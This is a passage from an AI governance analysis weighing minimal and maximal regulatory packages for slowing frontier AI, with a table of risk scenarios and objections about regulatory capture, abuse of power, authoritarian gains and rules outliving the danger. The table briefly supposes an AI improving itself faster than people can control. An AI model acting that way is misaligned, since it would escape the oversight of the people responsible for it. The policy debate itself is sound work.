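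| AI improves itself faster than people can control | Little effect | Prevents it for as long as the limits on research hold |
| A state secretly builds a decisive lead | Little effect | Delays it, perhaps by years |
| Companies replace workers with existing models | No effect | No effect |

The minimal package is worth having even if nothing follows it, because it costs little, exposes few secrets and deals with dangers that already exist. But it does not slow the race, and it hardly affects the dangers that lead people to propose a slowdown. It could do harm if politicians took it as proof that they had solved the problem, much as the chemical industry's pledge calmed the public without reducing pollution.

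The maximal package could prevent much more, but the two countries could not check it properly for at least a year or two, and each would have to trust the system with its most valuable industry. Incident reports and shared tests would help them prepare for it, because inspectors and officials would learn to work together before a mistake could do serious harm.

### Objections to such powerful bodies

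The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" refers to the fear that regulation would protect the leading companies. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. Applying the rules only to frontier models would spare nearly all small companies but would not help the few that hope to catch up. For them, the type of limit matters. If every company may use only 5% of its compute for capability research, the company with the most compute stays ahead. If the law limits how capable a model may be, companies below the limit can continue at full speed until they reach it.

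A president could use a regulator that can stop any training run to punish enemies or spare friends. The AI Futures Project considers fixed limits on compute safer in this respect than estimates of risk, because they apply equally to everyone and make favouritism easier to spot. Bias in an assessor's estimate would be hard to prove. It would help to use several assessors, give their estimates the same weight for every company, publish the reasons for each decision and let companies challenge it in court. State laws and private lawsuits would be a further check if the regulator failed to act. These safeguards are also reasons to regulate several companies rather than merge them into a single national or international project.

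The objection to a deal between states is that it would strengthen an authoritarian government. China might gain chips, research and a say over everyone's AI, and a system for monitoring computers could help it monitor people. Inspectors could visit only large data centres and collect digital fingerprints of the work done there, not customers' data. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would exempt ordinary computers. But no likely agreement would stop the Chinese government from using existing AI against its own citizens. The United States accepted similar terms in its arms agreements with the Soviet Union because it thought nuclear war was the greater danger.

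Finally, the rules might outlast the danger, since agencies seldom recommend their own closure. Congress could have the law expire after three years unless it voted to renew it, but companies could then stockpile chips and data during the slowdown and all begin large training runs on the day the law expired. It would be safer to loosen the limits a little each year unless Congress voted to keep them.
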